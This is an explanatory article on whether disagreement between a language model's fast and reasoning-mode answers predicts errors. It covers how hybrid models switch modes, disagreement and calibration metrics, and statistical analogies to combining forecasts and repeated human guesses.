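# Disagreement between a language model's fast and deliberate answers as a signal of error

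## What are a model's fast and deliberate modes, and what counts as disagreement?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with each token depending on all the text before it. Many current models can answer a question either immediately (the fast mode) or after writing out a chain of reasoning, sometimes thousands of words long (the deliberate mode). A hybrid model offers both modes from one set of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the network behaves.

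The two answers often match. When they differ and the question has a single right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Disagreement is an appealing warning sign because checking for it requires no answer key or second model. But the same network produced both answers, so the quality of the warning depends on how much information the second answer adds to the first.

Hybrid models are common. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) switched reasoning on and off in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did the same with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and with Gemini 3 Flash, whose lowest setting is "minimal" rather than off. Much of the research uses Qwen3 because anyone can download its weights and see exactly what the switch does.

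### How the switch works

Nothing in the network changes when someone switches modes. Only the text that it continues from changes. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, put this in a formula. The probability of an output o given an input x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

P(o | x) = ∏ P(oₜ | x, o₁ … oₜ₋₁),

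and the weights behind P are the same in both modes. What differs is the prompt.

Chat software puts a user's question into a template that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Qwen3's template also has markers that open and close a block of reasoning. In the deliberate mode, the model writes this block and then answers. In the fast mode, the software inserts an empty block before the model starts writing, so the model begins with the answer. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compared the finished prompts for the two modes and found that they differed only in the empty block and some white space.

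An empty block would have no particular effect on a network that was never trained with one. According to Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers gave the block its effect in the largest models by first training them to reason, then training them further on a mixture of examples, some with reasoning and some with the empty block. The smaller models learned both modes by imitating the larger ones (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, 2026).

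The same weights can score very differently in the two modes. Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest of the family, got 85.7% in deliberate mode and 40.1% in fast mode on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it got 92.7% and 89.2%. A gap as large as the one on the AIME limits how well disagreement can signal an error in the deliberate answer. The deliberate answer must be right and the fast one wrong at least 45.6% of the time. Since the deliberate mode is wrong only 14.3% of the time, it must be right in at least three quarters of all disagreements, so most of them reflect the fast mode's weakness at contest mathematics.

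The Qwen team used slightly different sampling settings for the two modes, which may explain a little of the gap. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, held the settings, the prompt and the grader fixed and changed only the reasoning. Althoubi also describes Bahuguna's earlier attempt at the same comparison, in which the company hosting the model accepted the reasoning switch but ignored it, so the output was identical either way. An experimenter who missed this would have recorded perfect agreement between the modes.

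### Three ways to get a fast answer

The obvious way to get a fast answer is to use the model's built-in no-think setting, but the model can still work through the problem in the ordinary text of its reply.

A prompt that asks for only the answer can put any model in fast mode, hybrid or not. Lei and colleagues used the instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, added a short cue such as "Answer:" to the end of the question. But the two modes then receive different instructions. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), which compares the same two kinds of answer to test whether written reasoning matters, warns that asking for only the answer may change how the model processes the question.

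The remaining method is to force the model to answer before it finishes reasoning. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, let a Qwen3 model reason, cut the reasoning off after a given sentence, closed the reasoning block, added the opening words of an answer and recorded what the model wrote next. Repeating this after every sentence gives a trajectory of answers, starting with the one given after no reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) made similar cuts but measured the probability of each of four options, which shows how close the runner-up was. Only the first answer in such a trajectory is properly a fast answer. An answer forced halfway through already draws on half of the reasoning, so its agreement with the final answer is less informative.

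These methods are not interchangeable. The table gives average accuracy for three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Lei and colleagues' experiments. For the last row, the software wrote "The answer is" and an opening bracket, and the model continued from there.

| Source of the fast answer | Yes/no questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-think setting | 83.9% | 77.7% | 83.8% |
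| No-think setting plus strict answer-only prompt | 83.9% | 72.7% | 71.6% |
| No-think setting plus forced opening of the answer | 74.7% | 59.9% | 32.8% |

The grading in the last row was harsh because it ignored any correction after the first bracketed answer. Even so, a fast mode that gets a third of the questions right will disagree with a good deliberate mode on most questions, and the deliberate mode will be right in most of those cases. Two papers that report "disagreement with the direct answer" may be measuring quite different things.

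Forcing is not always this damaging. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model's forced answer matched its most common reasoned answer on 67% of test questions.

### From two answers to a signal

In its simplest form, mode disagreement is a binary signal that is 1 if the two modes' final answers differ in meaning and 0 if they don't. The reasoning isn't compared, so answers with the same meaning count as agreement even if the reasons for them are incompatible.

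Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so a single pair of answers can disagree by chance. Taking several samples from each mode and comparing the distributions of answers gives a graded signal. Suppose ten fast samples give A six times, B three times and C once, while ten deliberate samples give A once and B nine times. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which compares a model's answers alone and under group pressure, supplies two suitable measures. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, here ½ × (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.1) = 0.6. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two, here about 0.31 bits. Both range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

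A simpler graded measure is the chance that one random fast sample and one random deliberate sample differ. In the example it is 1 − (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.67. It can differ greatly from the other two measures. If both modes split evenly between A and B, the distributions are identical and the total variation distance is 0, yet a random pair disagrees half the time. The distance measures only how the answer distribution changes when reasoning is switched on, while the pairwise chance also includes variation within each mode, which repeated sampling in a single mode would have revealed anyway.

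Measuring disagreement requires a way to decide whether two answers are the same. For multiple-choice questions, one compares the option letters. For numerical questions, one first puts the numbers into a common format, so that "1,200" and "1200" match. Replies with no usable answer need their own category. Before Althoubi excluded such replies, one model appeared to give 20 distinct answers on a test with four options.

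Free-text answers are harder to compare. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, count two answers as the same if each entails the other, as judged by a language model or a smaller specialised model. This rule correctly matches "Paris" with "It's Paris". But when a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method treated a consistent model as uncertain. Datta and colleagues, comparing search queries, instead turned each query into a vector and called two queries equivalent if the cosine of the angle between their vectors was at least 0.9. Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, also list word overlap, which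 ignores context and so handles negation poorly.

Bad matching can bias the results as well as add noise. Wang and colleagues grade free-text answers by giving a judge model the question, the reference answer and the reply. If an over-strict judge of this kind both graded the answers and compared the two modes, it could mark a correct but unusually phrased answer as wrong and also as a disagreement. Disagreement would then seem to predict errors when it only predicted where the judge was too strict.

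### Hallucination, confidence and calibration

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) define it as a plausible falsehood and note that it is also commonly defined as text not grounded in the training data or the prompt. They asked an open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

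Farquhar and colleagues prefer a narrower term, confabulation, for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. The birthday fits this definition, but a popular misconception absorbed in training doesn't, because the model will repeat it every time. A method that compares answers tends to catch arbitrary errors because they produce mismatches, but it may miss stable ones. Most experiments score answers only as right or wrong, so their results cover errors of every kind, including arithmetic slips that few people would call hallucinations.

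Confidence is an estimate of the probability that a particular answer is correct. Lewis-Lim and colleagues distinguish it from uncertainty, the spread of answers a model might give, though Shorinwa and colleagues treat the two as mostly interchangeable. Confidence can come from token probabilities, a number the model generates as text, or how often answers agree.

A model is calibrated, by the usual definition, if a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) give this definition in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. They reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none reported calibration, so the developers' documents give users little help in deciding when to trust an answer.

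### Scoring the signal

Take an invented test of 100 questions, with the deliberate answer as the one under examination.

| | Deliberate answer right | Deliberate answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modes agree | 64 | 8 | 72 |
| Modes disagree | 16 | 12 | 28 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a signal ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. A yes-or-no signal produces many ties, and *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) follows the standard practice of counting each as one half. Here 80% of the correct answers come with agreement and 60% of the wrong ones with disagreement. The signal ranks the pair correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and produces a tie with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. AUROC is 0.48 + 0.44/2 = 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

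Calculating expected calibration error requires a numerical confidence for each answer. Answers are grouped into bins by confidence, and the error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. Suppose a developer assigns 95% confidence when the modes agree and 50% when they disagree. The accuracies are 64/72, or 88.9%, when they agree and 16/28, or 57.1%, when they disagree. The error is 0.72 × 0.061 + 0.28 × 0.071, or about 0.064.

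Replacing 95% and 50% with the true accuracies would bring the calibration error to zero and leave AUROC at 0.70. Assigning 80% to every answer would also bring the error to zero, but with an AUROC of 0.5. A signal can therefore have a low calibration error without being able to pick out mistakes, and its scores shouldn't be read as probabilities just because its AUROC is high.

The risk-coverage curve describes a system that may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) builds the curve by sorting the questions by risk score and measuring both quantities at each cut-off. In the invented test, answering every question gives 100% coverage and a selective risk of 20%, while answering only when the modes agree gives 72% coverage and a selective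 risk of 8/72, or 11.1%.

A yes-or-no signal has no other cut-offs. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, fills in the rest of the curve by taking the expected risk under a random order within each tied group. Under that rule, cutting coverage from 72% to 50% leaves the expected risk at 11.1%, because the system would be discarding agreeing answers at random. An application that needs 2% risk can't reach it with this signal at any coverage. The graded form offers more cut-offs but requires more samples.

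### What a second answer is for

People use a model's second answer to improve the first, to estimate confidence in it, and to decide whether to use more computation. People often discuss these uses as if they were the same, but success at one does not imply success at the others.

*Thinking with Nothinking Calibration* (2025) describes a method that runs both modes on a question and then a second round of reasoning to produce a more accurate answer. Self-consistency, which samples a model several times and takes the most common answer, is also meant to improve accuracy. In the invented test, the error rate rises from 11% to 43% when the two modes disagree. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but not a reason to switch to the fast answer, because switching every time would lose 16 correct answers and gain at most 12.

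Estimating confidence attaches a number to the answer without changing the answer. AUROC, calibration error and the risk-coverage curve assess this use.

To save compute, Lewis-Lim and colleagues used a system that answers directly, computes a confidence score from that answer, and turns on reasoning only if the score falls below a threshold. In realistic settings this cut the use of reasoning by 25–30% while preserving accuracy, although on Qwen3-8B no score consistently beat random selection. Disagreement between the modes can't serve as the trigger here, because detecting it requires the deliberate answer. It can only guide what happens next, such as drawing more samples, searching the web or asking a human. Even a perfect detector of wrong direct answers would waste some tokens, because it would also turn on reasoning for questions that both modes get wrong.

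## Why might two answers from one source be better than one?

Long before language models existed, statisticians studied whether to use the better of two forecasts of the same quantity or combine them. Clements (2017) describes an early test by Barnard, who in 1963 averaged two statistical forecasts of the world's monthly airline passenger miles and found that the average had a smaller error variance than either forecast. In 1969 Bates and Granger, in *The Combination of Forecasts*, also used airline data but allowed the two forecasts to have different weights, based on their past errors.

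### Combining two forecasts

Suppose two forecasts, f₁ and f₂, are both right on average. Their errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and a correlation of ρ. The combined forecast is

f = w f₁ + (1 − w) f₂,

and its error variance is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight for the first forecast:

w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

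In a hypothetical case, the first forecast's errors have a standard deviation of 2 and the second's have a standard deviation of 3. The first forecast is better, and its error variance is 4 when it is used alone.

| Error correlation ρ | Best weight on the better forecast | Error variance, best weights | Error variance, plain average | Expected squared error of the better forecast if the two differ by 6 |
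|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 2.77 | 3.25 | 6.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 3.86 | 4.75 | 4.59 |
| 0.67 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.25 | 4.00 |

With independent errors, the worse forecast still earns 31% of the weight and cuts the error variance by almost a third. At a correlation of 0.5 the cut is under 4%, and a plain average does more harm than good. At two thirds, which is the ratio of the two standard deviations, the worse forecast earns no weight at all. (Above two thirds its best weight is negative, so the combined forecast moves away from it.)

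The last column concerns disagreement as a warning of error. The better forecast lies (1 − w*)d from the best combination, where d is the difference between the two forecasts. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the better forecast's expected squared error, given d, is the variance of the best combination plus (1 − w*)²d². With independent errors, a difference of 6 therefore raises the expected squared error from 2.77 to 6.18. At a correlation of two thirds, the expected squared error is the same whatever the difference. So in this setting, the second forecast is useful as a warning only when combining it with the better forecast would also reduce the expected error.

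In practice the weights are hard to estimate. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) found that, in a survey of professional forecasters in the United States, supposedly optimal weights did poorly on new data until the forecasts were corrected further. The problem is worse when forecasts are highly correlated. Two forecasts that both have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.95 should get equal weights, but someone who overestimates the second standard deviation by just 10% will give the first forecast a weight of 1.375. A plain average avoids this problem because it needs no information about the forecasts' precision or dependence (Clemen and Winkler, 1986).

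### Two guesses from one person

The two guesses could come from one person at different times. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, split a guess into the truth, a random error and a systematic error, which is the person's consistent tendency to guess too high or too low. Averaging helps most when the two guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the truth is 100, guesses of 110 and 120 average to 115, which is no better than picking one at random. Guesses of 110 and 80 are just as far off, but they average to 95.

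Vul and Pashler tested this in 2008 with eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States (then 30.3%). After answering all eight, participants unexpectedly had to give a second, different guess for each question, 255 of them immediately and the other 173 three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in *Measuring the crowd within again*, a preregistered study with 471 students in the immediate condition and 140 in the delayed one.

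The table gives the mean squared errors from both experiments. The squared error of the average of two guesses equals the sum of their squared errors plus twice the product of their errors, all divided by four. The published mean squared errors are therefore enough to calculate an error correlation, which here includes any bias that the two guesses share.

| Experiment | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two | Implied error correlation |
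|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, immediate | 555 | 638 | 508 | 0.70 |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 | 0.55 |
| Steegen and colleagues, immediate | 589 | 615 | 541 | 0.80 |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 | 0.69 |

In all four groups, the average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess, even though the second guess was less accurate than the first. Vul and Pashler estimated that an immediate second guess was worth about a tenth as much as another person's guess, and a delayed one about a third as much.

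The replication confirmed the benefit of averaging but gave mixed evidence on whether a delay helps. Averaging improved on the first guess by about the same amount without a delay (48 points) as with one (50 points). This is likely because the delay made the errors less alike but also widened the gap in accuracy between the two guesses. The squared error of the second guesses was 14% higher than that of the first with a delay, and 4% higher without one. The two groups of students also differed from the start, since the delayed group made better first guesses.

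### Telling people to assume they were wrong

Herzog and Hertwig looked for a way to get a more independent second guess without waiting. They asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events. Half then simply guessed again. The other half followed an instruction based on an older technique called "consider the opposite". They had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, work out whether these reasons suggested it was too high or too low, and guess again from this new perspective.

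Averaging a student's two guesses reduced the error by 0.3 percentage points for those who just guessed again and by 4.1 points for those told to assume their first guess was wrong. Averaging with a randomly chosen other student's guess reduced it by 7.1 points. The share of guesses that fell on opposite sides of the truth rose in the same order, from 7.9% to 13.6% to 17.6%. Of the 50 students told to assume they were wrong, 12 ended up with worse estimates.

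A critique, *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, disputes Herzog and Hertwig's comparison. Students who simply guessed again could repeat their first answer, and repeating it can't produce a gain. Herzog and Hertwig measured each student's median gain across the questions, which is very sensitive to the number of repeats. Measures without this sensitivity showed no difference between the two groups. The critique suggests that people partly know when they can't improve on a first answer, and change such answers only when instructed to.

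There is also evidence that one step of the instruction can backfire. In nine experiments with 8,465 people, Gaertig and Simmons (2021, *The Psychology of Second Guesses*) asked some participants to say whether their first guess was too high or too low before guessing again. This question made people more likely to give a second guess that was more extreme than their first. Averaging the two guesses then helped less, and sometimes reduced accuracy, when the true answer was not extreme, but it helped more when the true answer was extreme.

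Averaging two answers can do more harm than good if the second starts from the first, even when the two look suitably different. Gaertig and Simmons illustrate this with an imaginary person whose guesses scatter randomly around the truth. If the second guess is a fresh draw from the same distribution, the average beats the first guess 64% of the time. If the person instead starts from the first guess and moves in a random direction, the average beats the first guess only 44% of the time.

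### The limit on one person's guesses

The largest test took place in Dutch casinos. In the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, the Holland Casino chain invited visitors to guess how many small objects were in a transparent container, with a prize of €100,000 for the closest guess. Many visitors guessed several times. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analyzed the resulting 1.2 million guesses in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, measuring errors on a logarithmic scale because guesses of large numbers have a long upper tail.

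The average of a player's first two guesses was more accurate than either guess in all three years. Guesses that a player entered at the same time had a correlation above 0.8, and averaging them reduced the squared error by 16–18%. Guesses made more than five weeks apart had a correlation of about 0.5, and averaging them reduced the squared error by about 30%. The pattern was the same in each contest, but the players chose their own delays, so this is weaker evidence about the effect of waiting than a randomised experiment.

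To find the limit, the authors wrote the error in guess j by person i as

xᵢⱼ = μ + uᵢ + vᵢⱼ.

Here μ is a bias that everyone shares, uᵢ is the person's own lasting bias, with variance τ² across people, and vᵢⱼ is random noise with variance σ². Averaging t guesses from one person gives an expected squared error of μ² + τ² + σ²/t. Averaging one guess each from T people gives μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T. More guesses from one person shrink only the noise, while more people shrink the personal biases too. Letting t grow without limit and setting the two expressions equal gives

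T = 1 + σ²/τ².

T is the number of people whose single guesses are worth as much as endless guesses from one person. It is related to the effective number of independent answers, a common measure of how much a set of correlated answers is worth. Players improved somewhat with practice, and after van Dolder and van den Assem removed this effect, T was between 1.46 and 1.57. The variance of personal bias was about twice that of the noise. Even in an idealised case with unlimited time between guesses, T was between 1.75 and 1.99, so endless guesses from one person were still worth less than single guesses from two people.

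Neither kind of averaging changes μ. In 2015 the geometric mean of all the guesses, which suits such skewed data better than the ordinary mean, was still 86% too high.

### Confidence as repeatability

These experiments measure whether a second answer improves accuracy, but not whether people can tell which of their answers are right. The latter is closer to the question of whether disagreement between fast and deliberate answers signals error. Koriat spent decades studying how well people can tell, beginning with a puzzle described in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (Koriat, 2008).

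In a 1975 experiment, participants matched pairs of foreign words such as "chou" and "mei" with pairs of English opposites such as "beautiful" and "ugly". They got 58% right, slightly better than chance, probably because some sounds suggest similar meanings to speakers of many languages. They also had some sense of which guesses were right. Accuracy rose from 54% for guesses they called wild to 66% for those they felt surest about, even though they had never heard of some of the languages.

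Koriat suspected that confidence depended on how popular an answer was, and that in that experiment the popular answer was usually correct. A second experiment deliberately included many word pairs that most people match wrongly. On those pairs, participants were more confident when they were wrong. In the 2008 study, which used two-option general-knowledge questions, people were also more confident in the answer most people chose, whether or not it was correct. They chose that answer faster, too, and were more likely to choose it again on another occasion. Koriat and Adiv (2015) review similar results from several other kinds of task.

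Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, explains the pattern as a kind of sampling. A person choosing between two options thinks of several considerations, picks the option they favour overall, and feels more confident the more the considerations agree. Confidence is then roughly an estimate of how likely the person is to make the same choice again. In language models, "self-consistency" instead refers to agreement among complete answers from separate runs.

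An invented example shows how the reversal arises in the model. Suppose a person recalls three considerations and follows the majority. On an ordinary question, each consideration has a 70% chance of favouring the right answer. All three agree 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³), and the person is then right 93% of the time. On a deceptive question, each consideration has a 70% chance of favouring the wrong answer. The three agree just as often and the person feels just as sure, but is now wrong 93% of the time. Recalling more considerations from the same memory would make the person more confident on deceptive questions and more likely to be wrong.

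The value of agreement therefore depends on the mix of questions. Koriat concludes that confidence is a good guide only when people are mostly right about the questions asked. Confidence would look useless on a test made up of trick questions and better than it is on a test made up of easy ones.

People can also combine their own confidence judgments. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) lists a 2020 study of this by Litvinova and colleagues among those in which combining one person's estimates improved accuracy. Part of the benefit is arithmetical. Suppose someone gives the same answer twice, with 90% confidence and then 50%, and we score each confidence by its squared distance from 1 if the answer is right or from 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. If the answer is right, the two scores average 0.13, while the averaged confidence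 of 70% scores 0.09. If it is wrong, the two scores average 0.53, and the averaged confidence scores 0.49. The improvement is 0.04 either way, a quarter of the squared difference between the two confidences, so averaging doesn't help someone who is 90% confident both times, even if the answer is wrong.

### How well the analogy fits a language model

The analogy is closest in that both modes of a hybrid model draw on one set of weights, much as both guesses draw on one person's memory. A falsehood stored in the weights is like a player's personal bias in the casino contests, which remained no matter how many more guesses the player made. An error that many models learned from the same web pages is more like the bias that all the players shared.

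Switching on a model's reasoning partly resembles Herzog and Hertwig's instruction, because both change how knowledge is used without changing the knowledge itself. But their instruction told people to assume their first answer was wrong and look for the cause, while switching on reasoning doesn't tell the model to do this. The model may start its reasoning by recalling the same false fact that produced the fast answer, and then build on it.

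Herzog and Hertwig (2014) suggest that a delay helps people because they forget the first guess and the knowledge behind it. A model that answers in a new conversation doesn't have its earlier answer, so it needs no delay to forget it. Waiting three weeks would add nothing, because the weights would be the same. If both answers come from a single reply, the later one depends on the earlier, as Jhang notes of estimates that a model lists together. Running the two modes separately is therefore closer to Gaertig and Simmons's fresh draw, while asking a model to reconsider an answer still in its context is closer to their riskier case.

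The two modes can also differ far more in accuracy than two guesses by one person. In Vul and Pashler's experiment, its replication and the casino contests, the mean squared errors of people's first and second guesses were within about 15% of each other, and in the casinos the second guesses were more accurate. On the AIME, Qwen3-235B-A22B was right more than twice as often in deliberate mode as in fast mode. By Bates and Granger's reasoning, a second source that is much less accurate than the first, and whose errors correlate with the first's, should get little weight, possibly none.

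The biggest difference is that most questions in research on mode disagreement ask for a name, an option letter or an exact result rather than a numerical estimate. A model's numerical guesses can be combined like a person's. Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, found that the median of many sampled guesses was usually closer to the truth than a single guess. But names such as Sydney and Canberra can't be averaged, so errors in them don't cancel out. One can instead average the probabilities of the options. In the earlier example, where ten fast samples split 6–3–1 between A, B and C and ten deliberate samples split 1–9–0, the averages are 35%, 60% and 5%, so B wins, as it did in the deliberate samples alone.

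Averaging two numerical guesses reduces the expected squared error, compared with picking one at random, by a quarter of the squared difference between them. When the answers are names, which can't be averaged, a difference shows only that at least one is wrong, and choosing between them takes further evidence.

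## What can agreement prove when both answers share the same errors?

Two answers agree either because both are right or because both contain the same error. For a single question, it is impossible to tell which from the answers alone. How often each happens across many questions depends on a few quantities, which differ between numerical estimates and answers such as names or multiple-choice options.

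### In numerical estimates, the shared error cancels

Suppose a model estimates the same quantity once in each mode. Write the error of each estimate as a shared part b plus a private part u:

e₁ = b + u₁
e₂ = b + u₂

The gap between the estimates is u₁ − u₂, the difference between their private errors, because the true value and the shared error b cancel. Suppose a town has 50,000 people, but the model learned a figure that is 10,000 too high. Private errors of +1,000 and −2,000 give estimates of 61,000 and 58,000. The gap is 3,000, just as it would be if the model had learned the right figure.

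The average of the two estimates has an error of b + (u₁ + u₂)/2. The gap can't reveal b, and on a single question it may not reveal the size of the private part either. Suppose the private errors are independent of each other and of b, and follow normal distributions with the same variance σ². The covariance between the gap and (u₁ + u₂)/2 is (σ² − σ²)/2, which is zero, and for normal errors zero covariance means independence. So the expected error of the average is the same whether the gap is 3,000 or 0. The gap still helps predict the error of each estimate taken alone, as it did for the better of two forecasts.

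Disagreement can still signal error in the average because the private variance σ² differs between questions. Suppose the shared error b has a variance of 9 on every question, while σ² is 1 on half of the questions (the steady ones) and 25 on the other half (the shaky ones). The average then has an expected squared error of 9.5 on steady questions and 21.5 on shaky ones. If the two estimates differ by 6, the question is almost certainly shaky, and the expected squared error is 21.5. If they match exactly, the chance that the question is shaky falls from 50% to 17%, and the expected squared error is 11.5. The shared error accounts for 9 of that 11.5, and even perfect agreement doesn't reduce it.

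Economists met the same problem when they used disagreement among forecasters to measure uncertainty about the economy. Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, showed that the uncertainty of the combined forecast equals the disagreement plus the perceived variability of future shocks common to all forecasters. Disagreement therefore tracks uncertainty better when the forecasting environment is stable. For a language model, the equivalent of stability would be shared errors of about the same size on every kind of question. A thoroughly learned falsehood violates this condition because it makes the shared error b large and the private errors small, so the estimates agree closely on a wrong number.

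### For names and options, collisions matter as well

When answers are names, errors don't have sizes, so the calculation uses shares of questions instead. Let r₁₁ be the share on which both modes are right, r₀₀ the share on which both are wrong, r₀₁ the share on which only the deliberate mode is right, and r₁₀ the share on which only the fast mode is right. Let the collision rate c be the probability that the two modes give the same answer when both are wrong.

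The modes agree when both are right, or when both are wrong and collide. Therefore

P(correct | agreement) = r₁₁ / (r₁₁ + c r₀₀).

They disagree when only one is right, or when both are wrong in different ways. The deliberate answer is right in only one of these cases, so

P(deliberate answer correct | disagreement) = r₀₁ / (r₀₁ + r₁₀ + (1 − c) r₀₀).

Suppose each mode gets 60% of questions right and their errors are independent. Then the probability that both are right, r₁₁, is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the probability that both are wrong, r₀₀, is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The probabilities that only one is right, r₀₁ and r₁₀, are 0.24 each. If two wrong answers match 20% of the time (a collision rate of 0.2), the modes agree on a wrong answer with probability 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032. The probability that an agreed answer is correct is therefore 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.032), or about 92%.

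If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, r₁₁ and r₀₀ each rise by 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144, to 0.504 and 0.304, while r₀₁ and r₁₀ each fall by the same amount, to 0.096. If the collision rate is also 0.6, an agreed answer is correct with probability 0.504 / (0.504 + 0.182), or 73%. Agreement is much weaker evidence than before, even though each mode is just as accurate.

The table gives these two cases and some variations, all with both modes 60% accurate.

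| Error correlation | Collision rate | Modes agree | Correct when they agree | Deliberate answer correct when they disagree | Deliberate errors that come with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 39% | 92% | 39% | 8% |
| 0 | 0.6 | 46% | 79% | 44% | 24% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 56% | 89% | 22% | 15% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 69% | 73% | 31% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 81% | 62% | 50% | 76% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 68% | 88% | 0% | 20% |

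The chance that an agreed answer is correct falls from 92% to 73% mostly because of collisions, where both answers make the same error. The odds that an agreed answer is correct are r₁₁/r₀₀ divided by c, where r₁₁ is the probability that both answers are right, r₀₀ is the probability that both are wrong, and c is the probability that two wrong answers match. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.6 lowers r₁₁/r₀₀ from 2.25 to 1.66, while raising c from 0.2 to 0.6 divides the odds by three.

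Two wrong answers to a yes/no question always match, so the collision rate is 1. If errors in the fast and deliberate answers have a correlation of 0.6, agreement on such questions raises the probability of a correct answer only from 60% to 62%. On a four-option question, two wrong answers match a third of the time if they are spread evenly over the three wrong options. The rate can be much lower on open-ended questions, but one popular misconception can push it back towards 1.

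In the last row of the table, the two modes are wrong on exactly the same questions but rarely give the same wrong answer. Every disagreement is therefore a sign of an error, and the signal's AUROC is 0.90, against 0.76 for independent errors with the same collision rate. The correlation of errors therefore doesn't fully measure how useful a second answer is. However, the fast answer can't correct the deliberate one if it is never right when the deliberate one is wrong.

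A test has to grade both answers to distinguish these situations. In the earlier invented test of 100 questions, the modes agreed on 8 wrong answers, and the deliberate mode was wrong in 12 of the disagreements. The fast mode might have been wrong in those 12 as well, which would mean both modes were wrong on 20 questions and gave the same wrong answer on 8 of them. Or it might have been right in all 12, which would mean both modes were wrong only on the 8 where they agreed. Disagreement is an equally good warning in both situations, but only in the second would it help to find out which answer to prefer.

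Error correlation is also hard to interpret when one mode is much more accurate. Qwen3-235B-A22B scores 85.7% on AIME in its deliberate mode and 40.1% in its fast mode. With those scores, the correlation can't exceed 0.33, which it would reach if the deliberate mode solved every problem that the fast mode solved. A correlation of 0.3 would therefore mean that the errors overlapped almost as much as possible, not that the modes were mostly independent.

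### How many independent answers a correlated set is worth

Shared errors also limit how much can come from asking more times. Suppose n estimates each have an error variance of σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. Their average has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, while the average of m independent estimates has a variance of σ²/m. Setting these equal gives the effective number of sources:

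m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As the number of answers, n, grows, the equivalent number of independent answers, m, approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it, where ρ is the correlation between the answers' errors. At a correlation of 0.6, two answers are worth 1.25 independent ones, a hundred are worth 1.66, and no number is worth more than 1.67. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives such limits for sources with normally distributed errors and calls the upper bounds "remarkably low".

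In the notation above, ρ is the variance of b divided by the total variance of b and u, so the ceiling is 1 + σ²/Var(b). Van Dolder and van den Assem's result from the Dutch casinos has the same form, with a player's lasting bias in place of b.

A few human experts are often enough to come close to the ceiling. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.82, an unlimited number of experts is worth only 1.2 independent ones. The formula requires the correlation between errors, because good experts' answers will be correlated simply from following the truth.

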